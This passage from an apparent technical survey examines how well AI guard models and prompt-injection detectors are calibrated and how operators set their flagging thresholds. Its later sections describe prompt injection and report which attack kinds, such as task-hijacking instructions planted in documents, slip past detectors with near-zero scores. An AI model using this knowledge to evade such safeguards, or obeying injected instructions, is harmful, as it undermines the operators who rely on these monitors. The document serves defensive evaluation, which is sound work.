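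OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) had earlier suggested that this would become less of a problem. It announced that the scores now matched the probability of a policy violation more closely and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". The two statements are compatible, since "more consistent" doesn't mean identical. But neither includes a measurement of how well the scores match observed frequencies, which requires a separate test. In June 2026 the developer document still described the model from September 2024, so the promise about future models had apparently not yet been tested.

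Even if the scores were well calibrated, they would give the probability that content violates OpenAI's policies, on traffic like OpenAI's. A medical forum has its own rules on self-harm content and its own base rate of violations, so its operator would still need to check the thresholds against examples from the forum.

According to Google Cloud, Google avoids part of the difficulty by not updating the configurable filter for a model version it has already released. Filter changes therefore can't invalidate a developer's thresholds until the developer moves to a new model. GovTech instead updated LionGuard's model and thresholds together, uploading new model files on September 1, 2024, and replacing all 21 thresholds the next day.

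## Safety-Flag and guard models: whether a score is a probability

Setting a threshold by quantile doesn't require a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of harm, but picking 0.9 because it sounds strict does. Researchers have measured how closely the scores of several open guard models match true probabilities, and most are far off.

### Two logits out of a whole vocabulary

A guard model computes a logit for each of the tens of thousands of tokens it could write next. Wang and Li's formula uses only the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" (or "no" and "yes", depending on the model's instructions). If the "unsafe" logit is 18 and the "safe" logit is 14, the difference is 4 and the score is 0.98.

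This arithmetic does not ensure that 98% of items scored 0.98 are harmful. Training raises the logit of the correct word and lowers the logit of the other. A model that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can keep reducing its training loss just by widening the gap between the two logits.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested guard models with no text to classify. When the prompt was a single space, Llama Guard 2 gave "safe" a probability of 98.9%, while the stricter version of Nvidia's Aegis guard gave it 29.4%. Because their scores differ so much on a blank prompt, the two models can't both be giving probabilities on the same scale.

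### Expected calibration error with three bins

Calibration studies usually use the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the label it chose. With two labels, confidence is never below 0.5. For example, a harm score of 0.02 is a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.98.

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the items into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items:

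ECE = sum over bins of (share of items in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Here is an invented guard model tested on 1,000 items.

| Confidence | Items | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 98% | 540 (90%) | 8 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 80% | 210 (70%) | 10 points |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 60% | 60 (60%) | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 7.8%. A reliability diagram is a bar chart of the same figures, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The bars of a perfectly calibrated model end on the diagonal. The bar for the most confident bin ends at 90%, below the diagonal's 98%, so the model is overconfident in that bin.

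A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be a poor detector. On a test set that is half harmful, a model that scored every item just above 0.5 would have an ECE of almost zero, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag everything and be right only half the time. ECE is also a poor measure of calibration at the highest scores, where a strict threshold sits. If the scores of the top 0.1% of items were each off by 90 percentage points, they would add at most 0.09 points to the ECE.

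### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, all of which can judge responses and six of which can also judge prompts. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary benchmarks ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (the original Llama Guard) for prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% for responses. Liu and colleagues consider an ECE above 10% poor.

Most of the models were overconfident. On one test set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned a confidence above 90% to most of their verdicts. Many of the errors were harmful prompts classified as safe with high confidence. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.4% of the benign prompts in that set but missed 60.9% of the harmful ones.

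Jailbreaks raised the ECE of the models that had a low ECE on plain requests. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 8.8% on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 46.2% on a separate set of HarmBench requests wrapped in jailbreaks. WildGuard's ECE rose from 6.3% to 34.9%. The original Llama Guard's ECE hardly changed, because it was already 68.1% on the plain requests, and both Aegis models had a slightly lower ECE on the jailbreaks. All the guard models that judged both prompts and responses had a lower ECE on the responses to these attacks than on the prompts.

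Liu and colleagues also report that WildGuard's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts. At that F1, at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above the error rate, so it can't explain an ECE of 34.9%. Either WildGuard was often right with too little confidence, or the two figures were calculated from different sets of verdicts.

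### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T. If z is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, the new score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. To fit T, a researcher tries many values on a set of labelled items and keeps the one with the lowest log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the true label).

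Suppose 100 items all have z = 4, and 73 of them are harmful. With T = 1, the score is 0.98. Each harmful item adds 0.02 to the loss and each benign one adds 4.02, so the average loss is 1.10. With T = 4, z/T is 1 and the score is 0.73. Each harmful item then adds 0.31 and each benign one 1.31, so the average loss falls to 0.58. T = 4 gives the lowest average loss on these items because the score matches the share that are harmful.

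Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, and applied it to every other dataset. Average ECE on prompts fell only slightly, from 28.5% to 26.3% for Llama Guard and from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard. For MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model on responses, average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Temperature scaling helped less than hoped partly because of the labelled examples used to fit the temperature. On prompts from the WildGuard test set, a temperature fitted on XSTest lowered Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while one fitted on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data lowered it to 19.9%.

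### Contextual calibration

An operator without labelled data can try contextual calibration, which adjusts the model's scores using its response to a blank input. The operator runs the guard model with its usual instructions and a space in place of the user's text, then records the probabilities of the two labels. For each real item, the operator divides each label's probability by its probability for the blank input, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

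Llama Guard 3 rates a blank prompt 90.5% "safe" and 9.5% "unsafe". Suppose it rates a real prompt 70% "safe" and 30% "unsafe". Dividing each score by the matching blank-prompt score gives 0.70 / 0.905 = 0.77 for "safe" and 0.30 / 0.095 = 3.16 for "unsafe". Rescaling these results to sum to 1 gives an "unsafe" score of 0.80.

Contextual calibration moved this prompt's score from below 0.5 to above it, which temperature scaling cannot do. It adds a constant to every logit difference, so it keeps the ranking but changes the original score that acts as the threshold. Flagging at a corrected score of 0.5 is the same as flagging at an original score of 0.095 for Llama Guard 3, and 0.005 for WildGuard, which assigns a blank input a 99.5% probability of "safe".

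Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works better than temperature scaling for prompts, with WildGuard as the main exception, but their results by dataset seem less encouraging. The correction made WildGuard flag many more prompts. This lowered its ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, where all the prompts are harmful, but raised it from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where 87% are benign. The stricter Aegis guard leans towards "unsafe" when given a blank input, so the correction pushed it towards "safe". Its ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.5% on ToxicChat and rose from 50.5% to 58.7% on HarmBench.

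Two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts, and the averages weight all seven equally. Live traffic is nearly all benign, so a correction towards "unsafe" would probably make results worse there.

The researchers also tried batch calibration, which estimates a model's bias toward one class from its average score on a batch of real items. If most of the batch really belongs to one class, the method corrects for that imbalance as if it were model bias. On a set of 100 harmful prompts, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%.

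### Safety-Flag: six models that err in different directions

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests general-purpose models and guard models on the same set of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Hu asked six general-purpose models to choose between (A) flagging the content and (B) not flagging it, and computed scores from the logits of the two letters. The temperatures and ECEs in the table are averages over 20 random splits, each using half the items to fit the temperature T and the other half to measure ECE.

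| Model | FPR | Harmful items missed | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

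Llama flagged 85% of the benign items, and OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. But OLMo tied for the lowest ECE before scaling, so someone choosing a moderator by ECE might pick the one that lets most harm through.

All six temperatures are well above 1, so all six models were overconfident. Scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, a much better result than Liu and colleagues got. Hu fitted each temperature on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, while Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on XSTest and applied them to other data. Liu and colleagues also tried no temperature above 5, and five of Hu's six are higher, though Hu's are for general models rather than guards.

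Llama has the highest ECE after temperature scaling because its main fault is a bias towards "flag". On balanced data, only about 52% of its flags were correct. Dividing a logit by T shrinks it but can't change its sign, so temperature scaling can at best bring the scores of those flags close to 0.5. Platt scaling also fits a shift, so it could correct the bias.

A model's lean toward or away from flagging depends on trivial details of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters, so that (B) meant "flag", Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Gemma had over-flagged a set of moral judgments, but after the swap it missed 46% of the immoral actions in that set. A temperature or threshold fitted with one version of the prompt therefore can't be relied on for another.

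Hu also tested four guard models, on six of the seven benchmarks. They had lower FPRs than the general models (4% to 19%, against an average of 33%) and lower ECEs (7.6% to 17.8%, against 20.5%). But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. WildGuard and Aegis had the lowest ECEs, but both were trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

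To help operators choose, Hu adds up the expected cost of errors as

R = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the base rate and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false flag. By this measure OLMo is the best choice when no more than 5% of content is harmful. But at a base rate of 5% with equal costs, OLMo costs 0.12 per item and a system that flags nothing costs 0.05. The formula compares the models only at their default operating points. An operator with access to the scores could raise the threshold of a model that ranks items better, and would probably beat OLMo that way.

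### LLaDA-Guard, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard

*Safety Reconstructed* presents LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that hides some of the words in a prompt or response and estimates how well it can fill them in, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods as the logit, rather than taking its score from a verdict word. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

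| Guard model | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 |

LLaDA-Guard is the best calibrated, but its ECE is still 16% on OpenAI's moderation data. It's also unclear how much of its lead comes from filling in hidden words. The researchers tested the same model with an ordinary verdict word, but compared the two versions only on AUPRC and F1, not ECE.

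NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high. Log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, which a strict threshold can't filter out.

ECEs from different papers are hard to compare. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest Qwen3Guard on some of the same benchmarks as *Safety Reconstructed* and found far lower ECEs, 4.5% rather than 28.8% on OpenAI's moderation data and 2.1% rather than 10.5% on BeaverTails. *Safety Reconstructed* used Qwen3Guard's strict setting, which probably accounts for much of the difference. If the benchmark's labels treat controversial content as safe and the guard model treats it as unsafe, the scores will look badly calibrated even if they are sensible.

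Pham and colleagues also tested guard models on inputs that most had not been trained on, such as logs of an AI agent's actions and checks against a custom policy. Every public guard model had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these. The model they trained themselves averaged an ECE of 30% on the new inputs without calibration. Fitting a temperature on more familiar inputs lowered that to 18%, and a training penalty for overconfidence lowered it to 8%.

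### What temperature scaling does to a threshold

Temperature scaling never changes a logit's sign, so all decisions at a threshold of 0.5, where the logit is zero, stay the same. Decisions at any other fixed threshold can change.

In the earlier example, an item with a logit of 4 has a score of 0.98 before scaling and 0.73 after division by 4. An operator who keeps flagging at 0.9 will now miss it. To keep the old decisions, the operator has to lower the threshold to 0.63, because a score of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.2, which becomes 0.55 after division. Leaving the threshold at 0.9 would be the same as using 0.99985 on the old scores.

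This is easy to miss when someone else does the scaling. If a vendor improves its classifier's calibration, every threshold its customers have set can stop working as intended, even if the vendor truthfully tells them that the classifier ranks items just as before.

### A threshold derived from costs

If scores are real probabilities, an operator can calculate a threshold without any threshold-setting data. Let c_FP be the cost of a false flag and c_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging an item that has probability p of being harmful is then worthwhile when

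p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

This is the general form of the 1 / (1 + w) rule for separate categories of harm. Researchers usually credit it to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). When the costs change, the operator can recalculate the threshold in seconds without new data.

*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the rule fails if the scores only rank the items. An overconfident model gives 0.99 to items that are harmful 80% of the time and 0.01 to items that are harmful 20% of the time. An operator who needs to flag anything with more than a 5% chance of being harmful would let the second group through.

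In tests on other classification tasks, the cost rule worked much better for a well-calibrated model than for a poorly calibrated one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined models that either act on an item automatically or send it to a person. A wrong action cost ten times as much as a review, so under the cost rule a model should act only when its score is above 0.9. Following the rule with the well-calibrated model cost 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 for a threshold fitted to data. With the poorly calibrated model it cost 0.99 per item, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.79.

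When a wrong action cost 100 times as much as a review, the results were mixed. For one model, the fitted threshold depended on a handful of errors, and its cost on new data was 0.90, against 0.59 for the cost rule. For another, temperature scaling made the cost rule worse, raising its cost from 0.83 to 1.01. A single temperature fits the bulk of the scores, which can need a different correction from the extremes.

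If the scores are bad enough, the break-even rule can make the same decision for every case. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), a fixed break-even threshold sent every ticket to a person for seven prompted models. In *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), a threshold found on validation data was consistently higher than the theoretical one and cost less.

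### Correcting for the base rate

Researchers fit temperatures on test sets that are often half harmful, as Safety-Flag's is. A score that is accurate there is far too high for live traffic. Suppose a score of 0.95 is accurate on balanced data and one item in 1,000 is harmful in deployment. The correction works with odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

1. A score of 0.95 means odds of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1.
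2. The test set's own odds are 1 to 1, so all of the 19 comes from the text itself.
3. The odds in deployment before anyone reads the text are 1 to 999.
4. Multiplying gives 19 to 999, a probability of 19 / 1,018, or about 1.9%.

For a test set with a different balance, the operator also divides by the test set's odds. In this example, the correction subtracts 6.9 from every item's logit. LLaDA-Guard's probabilities need the same correction, because *Safety Reconstructed* derives them by assuming that safe and unsafe text are equally common.

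| Score on balanced data | Probability if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | If 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 9.1% |

Operators can combine the correction with the cost rule. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the operator should flag anything with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. At a base rate of one in 1,000, that corresponds to a balanced score of 0.91. Applying the 0.01 threshold to the uncorrected scores would flag a large amount of harmless traffic.

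Hardly anyone knows the base rate to within a factor of two, and an error in it carries over almost in full to the corrected probabilities. The correction also assumes that only the mix of harmful and benign messages has changed, so benign traffic should resemble the benign test items. But benchmarks often use deliberately confusing benign items, which are very different from most real messages.

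Scores at the high end of the scale are also hard to verify. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 had no practical effect on the balanced set, but in deployment it's the difference between a 9% and a 50% chance of harm. If a score of 0.999 is accurate, benign items should get it a thousandth as often as harmful ones do, and Safety-Flag's roughly 700 benign items are too few to confirm such a low rate. An ECE of 4% after scaling doesn't show that the highest scores are accurate, because it mostly reflects the middle and the bulk of the scores.

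### The customary threshold of 0.5

Flagging at 0.5 is the right policy if scores are accurate probabilities for the operator's traffic and false positives are as bad as false negatives, but few operators meet both conditions.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested three models at different thresholds on prompts and responses from seven Southeast Asian countries, in local languages and English. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds. Results for Gemma 3 27B, a general model, barely changed with the threshold, and it flagged too much at every setting.

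Some of that gap would appear even if the scores were perfectly calibrated. F1 equals 2 × TP / (items flagged + harmful items). Flagging one more item with probability p of being harmful adds an average of 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 when p is more than half the current F1. A calibrated classifier whose best F1 is 0.8 therefore reaches it at a threshold of 0.4. The peak at 0.1 is much lower, so items scoring between 0.1 and 0.4 must, overall, have been harmful more often than their scores suggested.

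A threshold of 0.1 is not a good default either. F1 depends on precision, which depends on the base rate, so a threshold that gets a high F1 on a benchmark full of harmful prompts could flag far too much real traffic.

*Safety Reconstructed* defends 0.5 because operators often don't know the ratio of harmful to benign items needed to tune a threshold, and because guard models train on data with many different ratios. That is a fair reason not to tune each model to each benchmark, but using 0.5 for every model still favors some models over others. In the paper's results, the smallest ShieldGemma has an AUPRC of 90.9% on one set of responses but an F1 of 26.2%, because it ranks the harmful responses well but gives most of them scores below 0.5. At a fixed false-positive rate, it would look like a reasonable classifier.

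Tasawong and colleagues also labelled items "sensitive" when their annotators had no clear majority for safe or harmful. All three models tended to score these items close to 0 or 1, rather than near 0.5 as one might hope.

### Whether ranking is enough

An operator with one classifier and a false-positive budget can ignore nearly all of this. Temperature scaling, contextual calibration and base-rate correction all preserve the order of the scores, so they don't change which inputs the quantile rule flags. The rule also sets the threshold directly from the highest benign scores, where calibration is hardest to verify. The operator still needs a good sample of benign traffic, but fitting a temperature also requires labelled data, including harmful examples.

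Sending uncertain items to human reviewers doesn't require probabilities either, if the operator decides in advance how many to send. When Hu removed the least confident half of the items, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma and from 46.4% to 33.2% for Llama. Temperature scaling can't change those figures, but calibration does matter if the operator uses a fixed confidence level instead. Under that rule, Pham and colleagues' uncalibrated model kept only 34% to 42% of the unfamiliar inputs for automatic decisions, while the calibrated version kept 73% to 78%.

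The case for probabilities is stronger when there is more than one score to combine. Suppose two classifiers each give an item 0.8, both are calibrated on balanced data, and their mistakes are independent. Each score means odds of 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1 and the combined score is 0.94. Multiplying odds is the same as adding logits, so if one classifier is overconfident, its large logits will dominate the sum. Anthropic avoided this by using test results to choose the weights for its two classifiers' logits. This works, but the weights have to be chosen again whenever either classifier changes.

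To compare scores across categories of harm, such as those in OpenAI's API, an operator could replace each score with its rank among benign items, so that 0.999 always means "higher than 99.9% of benign traffic". A given threshold would then produce the same false-positive rate in every category. But a reviewer with time for one more item couldn't use the ranks alone to judge which of two items is more likely to be harmful, since sexual content was about 50 times as common as threatening hate speech in OpenAI's traffic. To judge that, or to weigh false positives against missed harms, the operator needs probabilities that are at least roughly right.

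Some newer guard models make both approaches difficult. A reasoning guard writes out an analysis before its verdict, and the analysis usually determines the verdict before the model generates the verdict word. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such model's scores were at 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall, because so many benign and harmful items were tied at the top score. A guard model in the same paper that gives its verdict in a single step had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling lowered to 1.5% with a single temperature. Temperature scaling can't help the reasoning guard in the same way, because items with identical scores still have identical scores at every temperature.

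## Prompt-injection detectors: a fixed threshold facing new attacks

A prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email, a web page or a software tool's output, to make the model do what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked for. Operators often set a detector's threshold once, using the data they have, and attackers then try other kinds of attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors, keeping each threshold fixed while the kind of attack changed. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the kind, and gave the missed ones scores close to zero.

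### Thresholds of 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021

The detectors were ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 benign prompts, so four of them scored above it. The thresholds were very low because the detectors score nearly all benign prompts close to zero. With only 399 prompts, the true FPR could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.5%, even on prompts of the same kind.

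Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of benign inputs flagged.

| Test set | Attacks | ProtectAI v2 (0.028) | Prompt Guard 2, 86M (0.004) | Prompt Guard 2, 22M (0.021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 263 | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
| Documents with harmful content | 60 | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
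| Documents that hijack the task | 150 | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |

The detectors missed more than half of the direct injections, even though these came from the same dataset as the 399 benign prompts. They did much better on jailbreaks from a different dataset, and Biswas attributes this to the detectors having been built for such prompts. So changing the attacks doesn't always make detection worse, and it doesn't explain all of the misses.

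The documents come from BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables and other material. Biswas also ran these attacks on a small open model with no other defence, and 41% of them worked. For ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard, the missed attacks worked about as often as the caught ones, so the detectors were not just missing weak attacks.

The document tests are small. With 60 attacks, ProtectAI v2's miss rate of 65% has a 95% interval of 53% to 77%. The documents were also short, with a median of 19 tokens, so the rates could be quite different for ordinary emails.

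### How confident the misses were

Biswas measures the confidence of a detector's misses with a number called severity:

severity = average of (1 − score) over the missed attacks.

If a detector misses three attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.008, their average score is 0.004 and the severity is one minus that, or 0.996. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses. Severity hardly differed between the two sizes of Prompt Guard, although the smaller one missed far more attacks.

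Part of this result follows from the thresholds. A missed attack scores below the threshold, so severity is always above one minus the threshold. For the larger Prompt Guard, that minimum is 0.996. Misses spread evenly between 0 and 0.004 would have a severity of 0.998, which is what Biswas measured on the documents. Biswas points out the minimum and also checks the average score of the misses, which was between a thirtieth and a half of the threshold. ProtectAI v2's severity of 0.999 on direct injections is more informative because it is well above that detector's minimum of 0.972.

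Severity also depends on the scale of the scores. Temperature scaling with T = 4 would raise a score of 0.002 to 0.17, which would lower the severity of that miss from 0.998 to 0.83. If the operator moved the threshold to match, the detector would still miss the same attacks as before.

High severity is still a problem for any application that takes the scores at face value. A common precaution is to send uncertain inputs to a person or a stronger model. As Biswas argues, this would not catch attacks that the detector scores as almost certainly safe.

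### A calibration error of 0.062, or 0.907

Biswas proves that pooled ECE, which covers attacks and benign inputs together, can overlook such misses when attacks are rare.

Suppose a test has N inputs, including m missed attacks that each score at most ε.

1. The severity of these misses is at least 1 − ε, however many benign inputs there are.
2. Each missed attack is one input out of N, so it can add at most 1/N to the pooled ECE, and all of them together can add at most m/N.
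3. As the number of benign inputs grows, m/N falls towards zero, but the severity stays the same.

For example, suppose a detector gives every input a score of 0.001, including ten attacks.

| Inputs | Share that are attacks | Pooled ECE | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.9 points | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.9 points | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.999 |

In the last row, the scores are perfectly calibrated because one input in 1,000 is an attack. The detector is still useless, since it gives attacks and benign inputs the same score.

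The larger Prompt Guard had a pooled ECE of only 0.062 on the documents with harmful content. Those tests had 60 attacks and 778 clean documents, so a detector that scored everything 0 would have had a pooled ECE of 0.072, only slightly worse. Biswas reports an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. This error is one minus the average attack score, so the attacks scored 0.093 on average.

Calling that second figure a calibration error is a little misleading, because it would not be zero even if the scores were well calibrated. Some attacks look harmless and should get a middling score. The figure is also a poor guide to the miss rate. At its threshold of 0.004, the larger Prompt Guard caught 47 of these 60 attacks, the best result of the three detectors on documents.

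### When a lower threshold cannot help

Whether a different threshold would catch the missed attacks depends on how many benign inputs score as high as those attacks. In this hypothetical example, two detectors each score 100 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs. Each cell gives the number of attacks caught, then the number of benign inputs wrongly flagged.

| Threshold | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
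| 0.5 | 60 / 10 | 60 / 10 |
| 0.4 | 90 / 15 | 60 / 11 |
| 0.01 | 95 / 60 | 62 / 60 |
| 0.001 | 98 / 500 | 80 / 500 |

Most of the attacks that detector A misses score just below 0.5, where there are few benign inputs, so lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches 30 more attacks and adds five false flags. The attacks that detector B misses get the same tiny scores as most benign inputs. Lowering its threshold enough to catch 20 more attacks would also flag 490 more benign inputs, so its operator needs a better classifier.

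The three detectors Biswas tested resemble detector B on the documents that hijack the task. Their AUROCs were 0.42 for ProtectAI v2, 0.63 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.59 for the smaller one. ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of the clean documents but only 30.7% of the hijacking ones, so flagging documents at random would have worked better.

The fixed thresholds were too low for these documents. When Biswas reset them so that each detector flagged 1% of the clean documents, ProtectAI v2's threshold rose to 1.000, and it missed 99.3% of the hijacks. The larger Prompt Guard missed 96.0%, and the smaller one missed all of them.

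Biswas traces the problem to what the detectors respond to. In a controlled test, the larger Prompt Guard's scores depended on whether the wording was harmful and hardly at all on whether somebody had planted an instruction in a document, so no threshold can fix the problem.

However, high severity does not always mean that the classifier is at fault. Biswas also asked Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, whether each input contained an injection, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. It missed 80.5% of the hijacks, with a severity of 1.000, but its AUROC was 0.909. The attacks scored close to zero, but most clean documents scored even lower. The model flagged only 0.1% of the clean documents, so its threshold could be lowered under a 1% false-positive budget.

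Biswas blames this purely on the threshold, but doesn't report how many hijacks the model would catch after a reset. The jailbreak detector MTK had a similar AUROC on one family of attacks and caught almost none of them at a 5% budget. To tell a misplaced threshold from a weak classifier, an operator has to reset the threshold on suitable benign data and measure the TPR again.

The same difficulty occurs with false positives. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three kinds of detector and tested them on harmless prompts about security and related topics. One detector, based on the language model DeBERTa, scored 32% of these prompts at 0.9 or higher and 63% at 0.1 or lower. The researchers tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps, and none gave both an F1 of at least 95% on ordinary test data and an FPR of 10% or less on the harmless security prompts from public sources. The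 DeBERTa detector's lowest FPR at that F1 averaged 22.6%.

Five training runs of this detector had best thresholds ranging from 0.01 to 0.904 but performed about equally well, presumably because so few inputs score between those values. ProtectAI v2's performance also changed little when Shire and Kim lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.002. It caught 91.3% of ordinary test attacks instead of 85.8%, but its FPR on the difficult harmless prompts rose from 21.6% to 32.2%. Those prompts are deliberately hard, so neither FPR estimates the rate on normal traffic.

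### From 73% detection to 2%

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu tested detectors at the default threshold of 0.5 and at a threshold set for a 1% FPR. The table covers two benchmarks, BIPIA and AgentDojo. AgentDojo simulates an AI agent using tools such as a calendar or a bank account, and Liu replayed its tool calls with and without planted attacks. The two judges are general-purpose models that Liu gave the user's request along with the text.

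| Benchmark | Detector | FPR at 0.5 | TPR at 0.5 | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | PIGuard | 20.0% | 73.1% | 2.1% |
| AgentDojo | ProtectAI v2 | 20.0% | 58.6% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Qwen judge | 6.7% | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| AgentDojo | Llama judge | 11.8% | 87.0% | 55.3% |
| BIPIA | PIGuard | 0.2% | 92.6% | 95.1% |
| BIPIA | ProtectAI v2 | 12.6% | 9.0% | 0.7% |
| BIPIA | Qwen judge | 1.4% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
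| BIPIA | Llama judge | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.3% |

Like detector A, PIGuard had a false positive rate (FPR) below its budget on BIPIA, and lowering its threshold slightly caught another 2.5% of the attacks. On AgentDojo, nearly all of its detections depended on a threshold that also flagged a fifth of the benign outputs. The Qwen judge kept most of its detections when its FPR fell from 6.7% to 1%.

False positives also add up over a task because a task usually needs several tool calls. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of a separate set of clean AgentDojo outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. The tasks averaged 3.5 outputs, so even an FPR of 1% per output could stop about 3.5% of them.

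Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs used to measure the result, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. In *Gate AI*, a company's evaluation of its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) call this "double-dipping", although they do it themselves when they match a competitor's FPR. They also say they chose their main threshold without using the test data, but elsewhere describe searching for it on the test predictions.

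The AgentDojo thresholds are less precise than they would be with 585 separate benign outputs. Liu ran the same tool calls once for each of three sets of attacks, so the 585 are 195 outputs counted three times. A 1% FPR limit allows only one of the 195 to score above the threshold. The true FPR of such a threshold on new outputs of the same kind could be from about 0.1% to 2.8%. The Llama judge's TPR of 55.3% has an interval of 27% to 75%, and Liu attributes this width to a few high-scoring benign outputs.

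Liu's results also qualify Biswas's conclusion that the detectors generally miss hijacks planted in documents. At an FPR of 1%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught only 10.4% of the BIPIA attacks, which fits Biswas's results, but it caught 69.4% of those in AgentDojo. Its detection rate therefore depends on the kind of attack and document.

Some newer detectors do better. Horizon-Labs, from 2026, caught 82.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo at an FPR of 1%, and all of those on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Its developers trained it on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between that data and the benchmarks. These results support the view that a better classifier is the remedy, but Horizon-Labs caught only 37.7% of the attacks on BIPIA. As in the jailbreak tests, nobody had adapted the attacks to the detectors.

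### Testing on a dataset the detector has never seen

PIGuard's 95.1% TPR on BIPIA looks less impressive because its training data includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Liu's main test used only attacks that were not in that data, but including the others would have raised the TPR only to 97.9%. Leaving individual attacks out of the training data is a weak test, because new attacks from the same source are similar in style to those the detector was trained on.

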